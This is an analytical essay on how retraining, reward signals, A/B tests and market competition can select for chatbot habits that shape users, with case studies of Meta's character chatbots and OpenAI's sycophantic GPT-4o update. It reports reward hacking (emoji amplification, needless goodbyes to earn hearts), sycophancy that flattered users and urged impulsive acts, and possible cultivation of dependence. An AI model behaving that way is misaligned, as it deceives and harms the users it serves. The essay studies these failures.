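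In an invented example, a character chatbot tells bedtime stories. One version finishes each story, while another breaks off and promises the ending for the next day. Annotators who compare the replies slightly prefer a finished story, so reinforcement learning slightly discourages breaking off. But users of the first version come back an average of 3 days a week, and users of the second come back an average of 3.15. The second version therefore has 5% more breadth, a larger gain than all but one of Meta's versions achieved. A developer who releases it for this reason has selected a habit that training was discouraging, even if the chatbot planned nothing and nobody at the company noticed the unfinished stories.

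This makes the A/B test an outer loop, like the population-based training that copied the best recommenders in the simulated news service. Meta's test can reward influence on users because it counts each user's behaviour towards the version they were assigned and runs for a week. A one-hour test would favour the version that finishes its stories, but a week is long enough for some influence on users to raise a version's score.

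However, the test does not reward a version for raising its successor's engagement. If Meta draws new random groups for each test, people whose habits V13 has changed will be spread evenly over both groups when it tests V14, and their habits will raise engagement equally in both. Shuffling the advice assistant's users between lines of versions had the same effect. The influence the test selects for may still last much longer than a week. Someone who gets used to talking to a character every evening may continue for months, but only the first seven days affect the choice of version.

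Higher engagement alone doesn't show this kind of influence, because the chatbots also improved in ordinary ways. V2 violated a character's instructions in 26.6% of test cases, and V8 did so in 5.8%. V9 wrongly refused 48.8% of real users' harmless requests, compared with 20.4% for V15. People have good reason to talk more to a chatbot that stays in character and answers them. Some of the gains also came from new features. In V9, letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of that version's gain. In V10, the main reason for the increase was chatbots producing images without being asked.

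A weakness of the depth measure is that it leaves out people who stop using the chatbots. Suppose half of 100 users send 2 messages a week and half send 20, for an average of 11. If a new version only drives away 25 of the light users, the remaining 75 send an average of 14 messages. Depth rises by 27%, although total messages fall from 1,100 to 1,050. Breadth would fall, so it is important that Meta looks at both measures.

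Meta could check for lasting influence by adding a second week to its tests, in which both groups use the same version. If a version had only given better replies, the difference between the groups should soon disappear. If people from one group kept coming back more often, the version they used in the first week had changed something about them, though not necessarily for the worse, since they might have learned what the chatbot is good for. Meta doesn't report such a comparison.

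### How strong the selection could be

The strength of the selection depends on how many versions compete, how much they differ in their influence, and how much of that influence the next versions keep. The following calculation illustrates this with assumed numbers, not Meta's data.

Suppose a company tests five candidates in each round and keeps the one with the highest engagement. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that differences in lasting influence on users explain 10% of the variance in the scores, while independent differences in quality, together with chance, explain the rest. The correlation between a candidate's influence and its score is then √0.1, or 0.32. Picking the highest score therefore raises influence by an average of

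1.16 × √0.1 ≈ 0.37

standard deviations per round. Over eight rounds, this adds up to about 2.9. The average candidate would then have more influence than 99.8% of the candidates in the first round, although the company never measured influence and nine tenths of the variance had nothing to do with it.

Other assumptions give the following totals after eight rounds, again in standard deviations:

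| | Influence explains 10% of the variance | Influence explains 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of two | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Best of five | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Best of ten | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The totals assume that each round's candidates start from the previous winner's level of influence and vary as much as the first candidates did. If retraining removed half of the accumulated influence each time, the total for the best of five would level off at about 0.7 standard deviations instead of reaching 2.9. Even a large total could still have a small effect on people. If one standard deviation of influence raised breadth by only 0.2%, 2.9 standard deviations would raise it by about 0.6%.

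Meta's account supports some of these assumptions better than others. The developers ran repeated rounds, and they kept varying the candidates by changing the data, training methods and features between versions.

The number of candidates is less clear. Meta runs an A/B test for every new version and every promising change to its training, but doesn't say how many it rejected. It describes some comparisons between two options, which are closer to picking the best of two than the best of five. In one, a different method of reinforcement learning raised breadth by 1.5%. In another, training on conversations with the latest version instead of earlier ones raised breadth by 1.6% and depth by 10.6%. All eight versions in the table, including V12, also count as deployed, so a poor result did not always prevent a release.

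Besides engagement, the developers track refusals, preachy replies, stock phrases and similar faults, and they can reject or repair a version that does badly on these. But none of the main measures they list would detect users becoming dependent.

The 10% figure is purely an assumption. Meta's published results don't separate lasting influence from anything else that raises engagement, so the true share could be close to zero.

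### What the next version inherits

According to Meta, each version's training starts from Llama 3.1, not from the previous chatbot. A habit therefore can't spread through copied parameters, as it did in the unit tests, but it can still pass through the data or the developers' choices. Developers keep the training methods that worked. The reward models learn from a growing collection of judgements and stay about as accurate on the older ones. The conversations Meta uses for training also contain replies by earlier versions.

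An experiment with emojis suggests how much these old replies might matter. To reduce emojis, the developers removed them from the text before scoring, so the reward model could no longer reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Meta concludes that the chatbot had copied the use of emojis from earlier turns in the conversations and amplified it.

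This is plausible, because language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. But the experiment doesn't rule out that a reward model that is not shown emojis may still give higher scores to the cheerful wording that often comes with them. To tell these explanations apart, the developers would have had to remove the emojis from the conversations given to the chatbot too, and they don't report doing so. Their work on repeated phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown" provides some further evidence for copying. Removing these from both the example replies and the conversations reduced such phrases by 60% in live use, though changing both at once makes it impossible to tell which mattered more.

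The emoji experiment also took place within a single training run, so it doesn't show a habit returning from one release to the next. Meta's figures for successive versions don't clearly show this either. The paper's text describes a sharp rise in emoji use in V11 and V12, but its results table lists emojis in about 16% of those versions' replies, compared with 28% for V1 and 20% for V10.

If copying does work this way, the habit of breaking off stories could survive a fresh start from Llama 3.1. Conversations with a version that had this habit would be full of unfinished stories, and the next version would train on them. The users who came back most often would also contribute the most conversations, unless the developers corrected for this. But Meta's efforts to clean up its training data would probably remove some habits, particularly those that developers can easily see.

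### Rewarding a heart emoji

Meta has also used a signal from users directly as a reward for its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. About one reply in a thousand receives one. The researchers chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. Long-term retention therefore influenced the choice of reward, even though each reward concerned a single reply.

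They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions on live users. Giving this reward a small weight raised the rate of love reactions by 9.7%, while the helpfulness score fell by 4%. A larger weight raised the rate by 28%, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The replies became more cheerful, and love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

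The version with the larger weight also began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in reply after reply. Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The goodbyes are another single-step hack. They would probably lower engagement in a week-long test, because a chatbot that keeps ending conversations gives people less reason to stay. The outer loop would then correct this fault for the same reason it might favour unfinished stories.

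Han and colleagues report the A/B results in hearts, not in how many people kept using the assistant. The link they found between the two suggests that the effect on use was tiny. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. Even the more successful version raised the average rate only from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the link were causal and held for such small changes, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02%.

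They also suggest using the reward model, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live tests. No users take part in this check, so a version can't pass it by making its users more attached during the test, but the check also can't detect harm that takes a week to appear. The researchers caution that retention (whether people keep using the product) is much harder to predict from individual replies.

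### A month instead of a week

An earlier study shows that the length of a test can change which version wins. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, worked on Chai, an app for chatting with artificial friends and characters. They left the chatbot's parameters unchanged. Instead, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one to send. The researchers compared three reward models with no reward model at all, each on a separate group of new users who kept the same system for thirty days:

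| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on whether people were still using the chatbots after a month. Chai usually compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours and ran a month-long test only if a system beat the previous best. Based on these figures, Chai could have rejected the second reward model before learning that it kept more users than the first.

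The gains in retention also grew throughout the month, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. A longer test therefore gives more weight to whatever makes people stay, which could be replies they rarely want to change or a growing attachment to a character. Irvine and colleagues didn't distinguish between these, and they ran only one round. They left the full cycle, in which the latest conversations would train the chatbot and the reward model in turn, for future work.

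## GPT-4o: a flattering update and users who wanted the old model back

Meta kept thumbs-up data out of reinforcement learning partly because such data reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up data to train a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back after users protested. The April update failed because of problems with its reward and tests. In August, users' attachment to GPT-4o influenced OpenAI's decision to restore it directly, rather than through training data.

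### How the April update learned to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers update ChatGPT by testing many small changes to the training process separately, then combining them in one model. Training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose weights affect how the model behaves. The April changes included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data.

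The resulting model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering reply 0.4 higher. If the developers add one new signal with a weight of 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the main signal, the candid reply still leads by 0.08. If they add both, the main signal's weight falls to 0.6 and the flattering reply leads by 0.04. Each change passes when the developers test it alone, but a model trained with both learns to flatter.

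None of this requires any influence on later feedback, because flattery is a single-step hack.

### Tests that measured whether users liked it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally had good results, but none of the evaluations it required before release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage patterns. The test therefore partly measured the same signal that the model had trained on, unlike the engagement test that exposed the fault in Meta's V12.

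Employees gave the New York Times a more detailed account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers created many candidates and narrowed them to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety. A version called HH won the A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account doesn't mention return rates, but it includes usage patterns among the test measures. A company spokesperson also told the newspaper that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

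If the employees are right, choosing HH may have rewarded influence on users as well as immediate approval, as Meta's week-long tests could. But neither account gives the test's length or the size of the difference, and people may simply have enjoyed each conversation.

Frequent use also does not show that people benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people, in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

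Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing. That is hard to reconcile with the account of three employees, who told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts say OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

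### Returning to an earlier version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that chief executive Sam Altman had admitted GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

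Users therefore did catch the fault, but mainly by complaining publicly after the model had passed its A/B test. The fault may have been harder to notice during the test because each participant saw only their own conversations. If ChatGPT praises someone's business idea, they may think the idea deserves it. The pattern is easier to see when people compare their conversations and find that ChatGPT praises everyone this way.

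The restored version, from late March, also had this problem. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included this one, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. A provider that compares each version only with the one before it can miss flattery that builds up slowly, because both versions share most of it.

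OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an opt-in trial phase for users. These changes make it easier for people to reject a version that scores well.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include some later corrections to other models. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of o4-mini after automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. In March 2026, it reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrasing resembles the invented chatbot's habit of breaking off its bedtime stories, although OpenAI doesn't say how it arose or whether it made people use ChatGPT more.

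Another planned remedy could create a new problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if long-term satisfaction means later ratings from the same users, it can reward a model for having changed those users, as the thirty-day test did with the advice assistant. OpenAI didn't explain there how it would measure satisfaction.

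### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT as each account received the new one. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, notes that there was no transition period. Existing conversations opened in GPT-5.

Many users objected. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author wrote that "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (Naito, 2025) analysed 150 posts in Japanese and English from 8 and 9 August. Users often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an "AI boyfriend". Because Naito collected posts about the removal, the sample shows what kinds of attachment existed but not how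 common attachment was.

Altman gave way on 8 August and promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. He said OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August, all paying users had it in their menu by default, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. Free users didn't get it back. According to TechBriefly (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the removal "a miss" and said he was surprised by how attached people were. He said OpenAI was working to bring GPT-4o's warmth to GPT-5.

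Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, was safer in some respects. They report that it validated users less and pushed back against delusions, and that a comparison by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found GPT-5 cold. According to four employees, Turley told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

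On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it went ahead. Business, enterprise and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside customized chatbots until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered what GPT-4o's users had wanted.

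The campaign has continued. The main petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). More than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices in February, and some campaigners now ask OpenAI to publish the model's parameters or at least promise not to delete them.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other software use its models, but that access is ending too. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists the original May 2024 version among the models due to close on 23 October, and Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reports that the shutdown went ahead. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

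### How attachment reached the decision

In the cycle examined so far, users' feedback affects the next version through training data or through the scores of competing versions. In August, feedback instead changed what OpenAI's managers decided. People had grown attached to GPT-4o while using it, so they protested when it was replaced. This could have happened even if OpenAI had never trained on user ratings.

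OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the options for adjusting warmth. GPT-4o returned for only six months, but the qualities people had missed could continue in its successors. Developers can reproduce a trait because customers ask for it, even if the new model inherits no parameters or conversations from the old one.

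Attachment to a particular version can also distort an A/B test. Randomly assigning users to versions cancels out a habit that raises every rating equally, as with the advice assistant, but not a preference for one version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new users rate an old model 7.0 and its replacement 7.2, while attached users rate them 8.0 and 6.5. If 10% of users are attached, the replacement averages 7.13 and the old model 7.10. If 15% are attached, the old model averages 7.15 and the replacement about 7.10, even though new users still rate the replacement higher.

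Public protest can work with far fewer people. After GPT-5's release, an OpenAI analysis found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report 800 million weekly users, so that would be 1.2 million people. They would barely affect an average rating, but they could easily fill a forum with complaints or cancel enough subscriptions for a company to notice.

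Altman's promise to watch usage also openly tied a model's survival to how many people chose it. But usage depends on more than preference. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports complaints that few people chose GPT-4o because a newer model was the default and only paying users could select the old one. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore had much control over the usage figure it cited for retiring the model.

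### Loyalty, or a trait that helps a model last

One ordinary explanation for the return of GPT-4o is that customers dislike losing a product they rely on, especially without warning. OpenAI says that some subscribers needed more time to move creative work to another model. 量子位 mentions a study of almost 1,500 posts in which some people wanted to keep GPT-4o because their work depended on it and others because they saw it as a companion. GPT-5 also made a poor first impression. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman said GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" because the system for choosing between models was down for part of a day.

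VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also restored o3 and GPT-4.1 for paying users, which supports this explanation because neither model featured much in the stories of friendship and loss. People can become attached to far simpler products too. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, active in November 2026, contains a request that the company keep two older text-to-speech models because "familiar voices matter".

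Alternatively, a trait of GPT-4o may have made people defend it. Unlike a text-to-speech voice, it could respond to each person's worries and praise them, and its style was a large part of what people missed. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports Altman's remark that some users said nobody had ever supported them before. If warmth and praise make people resist a replacement, models with these qualities will tend to stay in use longer, and developers will have a reason to build the same qualities into later models.

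The two explanations are compatible, since a company can earn loyalty with a product that is useful, flattering or both. A blind comparison could help separate them. If people who had never used GPT-4o also preferred its replies, its return would look more like a response to quality. If only long-standing users preferred them, habit or attachment would be the better explanation. Researchers would also have to test whether long-standing users still preferred GPT-4o when they couldn't recognize it.

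Users' attachment to GPT-4o clearly affected OpenAI's decision to bring it back, but this is not evidence that OpenAI had selected the model for its ability to create attachment, or that the model aimed to create it. The protests came after OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, so bringing it back could not have reinforced the behaviour that caused the protests. The warmth may have been a by-product of choosing updates that people liked. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it said that experiments and feedback showed users tended to prefer the new version.

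Selection for attachment would require a series of such decisions in which the models people were more attached to lasted longer or had more influence on their successors. One reversal can't establish that pattern, and the final retirement went against it. To test for it, OpenAI would have to measure attachment to each model before deciding its future, then check whether attachment predicted how long the model stayed available, after accounting for its quality, cost and place in the menu.

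## Several companies retraining on the same users

People who missed GPT-4o could have switched to another company's assistant and kept any habits they had formed with GPT-4o. When people use several companies' models, each company's data depend on all of those models. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation app that recommends a side road to so many drivers that it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest route. If drivers use several such apps, each learns from traffic that the others helped cause.

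### Two platforms that settle alone but not together

Take the platform that predicts how long people will watch a video, and suppose a second platform offers the same videos to the same people. Each platform retrains on its own data, and its next prediction is

1 + e × (its own last prediction) + c × (its rival's last prediction)

Here e is the strength of the platform's influence on its own data, and c is the strength of its rival's influence on those data. The rival might have such influence because people hear about a video that one platform promotes and then look for it on the other. With e = 0.6 and a first prediction of 0, the predictions develop as follows:

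| | Next four predictions | Settle at |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.18 | 2.5 |
| Two platforms, c = 0.3 | 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 | 10 |
| Two platforms, c = 0.5 | 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.64 | No limit |

With c = 0.3, each platform eventually predicts four times as much watching as it would alone, but takes longer to reach that level. With c = 0.5, each increase is 10% larger than the one before, so the predictions never settle. Either platform's predictions would still settle if the other stopped retraining. For example, if one platform kept predicting 1, the other's predictions would settle at 3.75.

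Two identical platforms with positive influence settle only if e + c is below 1. A company that considered only its own platform's influence, 0.6, would conclude that the platform would settle.

A platform without a rival can estimate its own influence from its retraining history, but a platform with a rival could get the wrong answer this way. If both platforms retrain at the same time with c = 0.3, the platform's estimate is 0.9 instead of 0.6, because its rival's predictions have been rising along with its own. It would get the right answer only if it retrained several times while its rival did not.

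### Stable equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, extend the theory of performative prediction to any number of providers. Provider i chooses parameters x_i, and its data come from a distribution D_i(x_1, …, x_n) that depends on every provider's choice. They define two kinds of equilibrium:

- In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each provider's model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce, if the provider treats those data as fixed.
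- In a *Nash equilibrium*, no provider could lower its own performative risk by changing its model while the others keep theirs. This takes into account how the provider's data would respond to the change.

If the losses are convex, the learning part of every provider's gradient is zero at a stable equilibrium. At a Nash equilibrium, each provider's learning and steering parts add up to zero. Plain retraining uses only the learning part, so having rivals doesn't by itself give a retrained model an incentive to steer.

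Narang and colleagues also prove when retraining converges. Suppose that the losses have a curvature of at least α, that provider i's gradient changes by at most β_i per unit of change in its data, and that its data change by at most γ_i per unit of change in all the providers' parameters taken together. Let

ρ = √[(β_1γ_1/α)² + … + (β_nγ_n/α)²]

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of retraining multiplies the providers' distance from it by at most ρ.

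For the two video platforms with squared error, ρ = √(2(e² + c²)), which is 0.95 at c = 0.3 and 1.10 at c = 0.5. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, since it fails at c = 0.39 but the predictions still converge. Each new provider adds a term to the sum, so a market can exceed the limit because more companies join, unless they reduce the influence of the existing ones. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also extends its stability result from one provider to several, with essentially the same proof.

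The biased coin shows how competition changes the incentive to steer. Suppose several forecasters publish forecasts for the same coins, and the coins respond to the average forecast exactly as they responded to the single forecaster. Each forecaster minimizes its own squared error. For coins marked +1, the results are:

| Number of forecasters | Stable forecast of heads | Nash forecast of heads | True chance at the Nash equilibrium |
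|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 75% | 78.6% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 75% | 75.6% | 75.1% |

When a forecaster exaggerates, the inaccuracy adds only to its own loss, but the coins become easier for every forecaster to predict. As the number of forecasters grows, each one has less influence on the coins and so less reason to exaggerate. Adding forecasters doesn't reduce exaggeration if they cooperate. Two forecasters that minimized their combined loss would both forecast 83.3%, the same as a monopolist.

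Cooperation between companies could be bad for users. Narang and colleagues simulated two ride-hailing companies, using data on Uber and Lyft in Boston and assuming that a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%. The companies' combined revenue was higher at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable one, and higher still when they maximized their joint result. The researchers call this the social optimum, but it doesn't include the passengers' interests. Most locations had higher prices and fewer rides when both companies took full account of how demand would respond.

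One company's restraint also did not make its rival more restrained. When one company ignored all these effects, the other earned more than when both took them into account.

### Retraining that never settles

The video platforms' predictions grow without limit because higher predictions lead to more watching. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies the opposite case, in which outcomes move away from the predictions. Route recommendations can have this effect, since a road gets slower as more apps recommend it.

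In Piliouras and Yu's model, several companies predict the same outcome from a set of features. Each company divides a total weight of 1 among the features, and in every round it shifts some weight towards those that would have reduced its error, by an amount that depends on its learning rate. Piliouras and Yu prove that, for a given amount of influence, the companies converge to a stable point if their learning rates are small enough, and that this point is also the best one for them jointly. But they prove for two features that any fixed learning rate leads to chaos once the companies' total influence is large enough. This means that, for many pairs of starting points, the two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and move apart again.

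In one of their simulations, the stable point puts 70% of the weight on one feature, the learning rate is 0.05 and the total influence is 14. If the weight on that feature starts at 20%, their formula gives 99.8%, 83.8%, 39.4%, 98.5% and 47.2% over the next five rounds. By the same formula, if each company had an influence of 1 and all started with the same weights, eight companies would settle at 70% from a nearby starting point, but nine would not.

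A company can prevent the chaos by making smaller updates, but new companies can bring it back no matter how careful the existing ones are. The chaos doesn't involve an incentive to influence people, since each company only adjusts to the latest data. It also depends on outcomes moving away from predictions. Chat assistants might have this problem if users got tired of a style once every assistant had adopted it. If users instead came to like whatever they saw most, the two video platforms would be a better comparison.

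### Users who move between providers

Users can also respond by changing provider, as passengers do in the ride-hailing simulation when one company raises its prices. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei et al., 2022) studies this response and keeps everything else about people fixed. In its model, each group of users moves towards the services with the lowest loss for that group, and each service retrains on the users it currently has. For example, if one language model is better at creative writing and another at homework questions, each will receive more of the prompts it already handles well.

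Dean and colleagues prove that the total loss over all users never rises in this process. They also prove that, in a stable outcome, each group uses only one service, except in finely balanced cases that a small disturbance would usually upset. If a group were divided between two services, one would usually suit it slightly better. More of the group would move to that service, which would then learn more from the group and suit it even better.

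The outcome can still be poor. In an invented example, 45% of users want answers of 100 words, 45% want 200 words and 10% want 600 words. The loss is the squared difference between the length a user wants and the length they get. Two assistants start by giving answers of 190 and 200 words. Users who want 100 words choose the shorter answers, and everyone else chooses the longer ones. After retraining, the assistants give answers of 100 and 273 words, and no group would do better by switching assistants.

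The average loss has fallen from about 20,000 to 13,000. But if one assistant gave 150-word answers and the other gave 600-word answers, the average loss would be only 2,250. That outcome is also stable, and the assistants would have reached it if they had started with answers of 200 and 210 words instead of 190 and 200. In the outcome they do reach, the users who want 600 words get answers less than half that long.

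A familiar worry about retraining is that a service neglects a minority, the minority leaves, and the service then has even less data about it. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, argues that specialization eases this worry. A minority can do better when a rival specializes in serving it, but no service does so in the example above. Dean and colleagues report a similar limit in a simulation with 50 groups, where they repeatedly divided one service into two and let users and services adjust. Total loss fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse off.

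Specialization also makes it harder to detect influence. Suppose one company's assistant decides for its users and another's explains, and each company's users prefer what they get. The assistants may have changed their users' preferences, or people may have chosen the assistant they already liked. In Dean and colleagues' model, preferences never change, so every difference between the companies' users comes from which assistant people chose. To find out whether an assistant influences its users, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or assign assistants at random.

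### Market share as selection

When users can leave, the market also affects which models survive. Suppose two assistants start with equal numbers of users. In each retraining cycle, one keeps 92% of its users and the other keeps 90%. New users replace those who leave, and they choose each assistant in proportion to its current share of users, perhaps because they follow their friends' recommendations.

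Each cycle then multiplies the ratio between the two shares by 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022. After 50 cycles the ratio is 3, so the first assistant has 75% of the users, and after 100 cycles it has 90%. This happens even if both companies train myopically and release every new version without comparing it to another. One of Dean and colleagues' rules for how users move similarly multiplies each service's share by a factor that depends on its loss. They note that the rule resembles replicator dynamics, a basic mathematical model of evolution.

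How far the shares move apart depends on where new users go. If everyone who leaves one assistant switches to the other, the first assistant's share levels off at 56%. At that point, the 8% of its users who leave each cycle are equal in number to the 10% of its rival's users who join it. Its share also levels off at 56% if equal numbers of new users join each assistant. A small difference in retention therefore leads to dominance only if popularity attracts new users.

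Market share selects between companies, so it can favour a habit only if the habit persists across one company's successive models. It might persist because the company starts each model from the previous one, reuses its data, or keeps the same standard for a good answer. A losing company may also copy the winner's style, which can spread the style even if the losing company survives. Population-based training spread cooperation similarly, by copying successful learners.

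An assistant that keeps 2% more of its users gains the same advantage in the market whether they stay because it is more useful or because they have become dependent on it. Market selection is probably slower and less precise than an A/B test. With monthly retraining, 50 cycles take more than four years, and in that time prices, advertising and new features will also affect which users stay.

### Who benefits from a changed user

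A company gains little from changing its users' habits if those users then switch to a rival. The advice assistant, whose decisions lose 0.2 points today and gain a full point tomorrow, illustrates how large this effect can be.

Suppose company A's assistant always decides and company B's always explains. Both have the same number of users each day, and each user returns to yesterday's assistant with probability s. A fraction s of A's users received a decision the day before, so A's ratings average 6.8 + s. B's ratings average 7.0 + (1 − s), because the rest of its users come from A and arrive already dependent. A's ratings are higher only if s is above 0.6.

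This assumes that a dependent user gives higher ratings to any assistant. But users might depend on A specifically, for example because it remembers their plans and past decisions. In that case B gets no benefit from A's former users:

| Chance of returning to the same assistant | A, which decides | B, if dependence carries over | B, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
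| 90% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

When users choose an assistant at random each day and dependence carries over, explaining wins, for the same reason that context swapping worked in the unit tests. If dependence doesn't carry over, deciding wins whenever s is above 20%. This suggests that competition weakens selection for influence if users move freely, while personal memory and obstacles to switching strengthen it. The example is invented, so confirming this would require measurements on real users.

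The same example suggests that a company's own A/B tests reward influence more readily than the market does. Suppose A compares a version that decides with one that explains, and users who return to A get the same version again. The version that decides wins if s is above 20%, even when dependence carries over to B, because the test compares A's versions only with each other and doesn't count the benefit to B. If s is between 20% and 60%, each company's tests would favour deciding, although a company that decided would get lower ratings than a rival that explained. Measuring versions against a rival that serves the same users would show the benefit to the rival, much as scoring two forecasters against each other on the same outcome cancelled the gain from steering.

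### How much power a provider has

*Performative Power* provides a way to test part of this inference. It defines a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that any action available to the firm could cause:

P = sup_f (1/|U|) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of people, z(u) is person u's current data, z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm deployed model f, and dist measures the difference between the two. The symbol sup means the largest value over all models the firm could deploy. The paper proves that a firm with little performative power can gain little by anticipating people's responses instead of learning from past data. In the paper, choosing a model by A/B test counts as one way of anticipating responses. If competition reduces a firm's performative power, it should therefore reduce what the firm gains from selecting models for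 their influence.

In the paper's theoretical model, competition reduces a firm's power over its users. People change their features to get a favourable decision from a firm, as long as the burden of changing doesn't exceed the value of the firm's service. A monopolist has the most power, particularly if it can set different requirements for each person. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, their power can fall to zero, because nobody needs to adapt to one firm's demands when the other's service is just as good.

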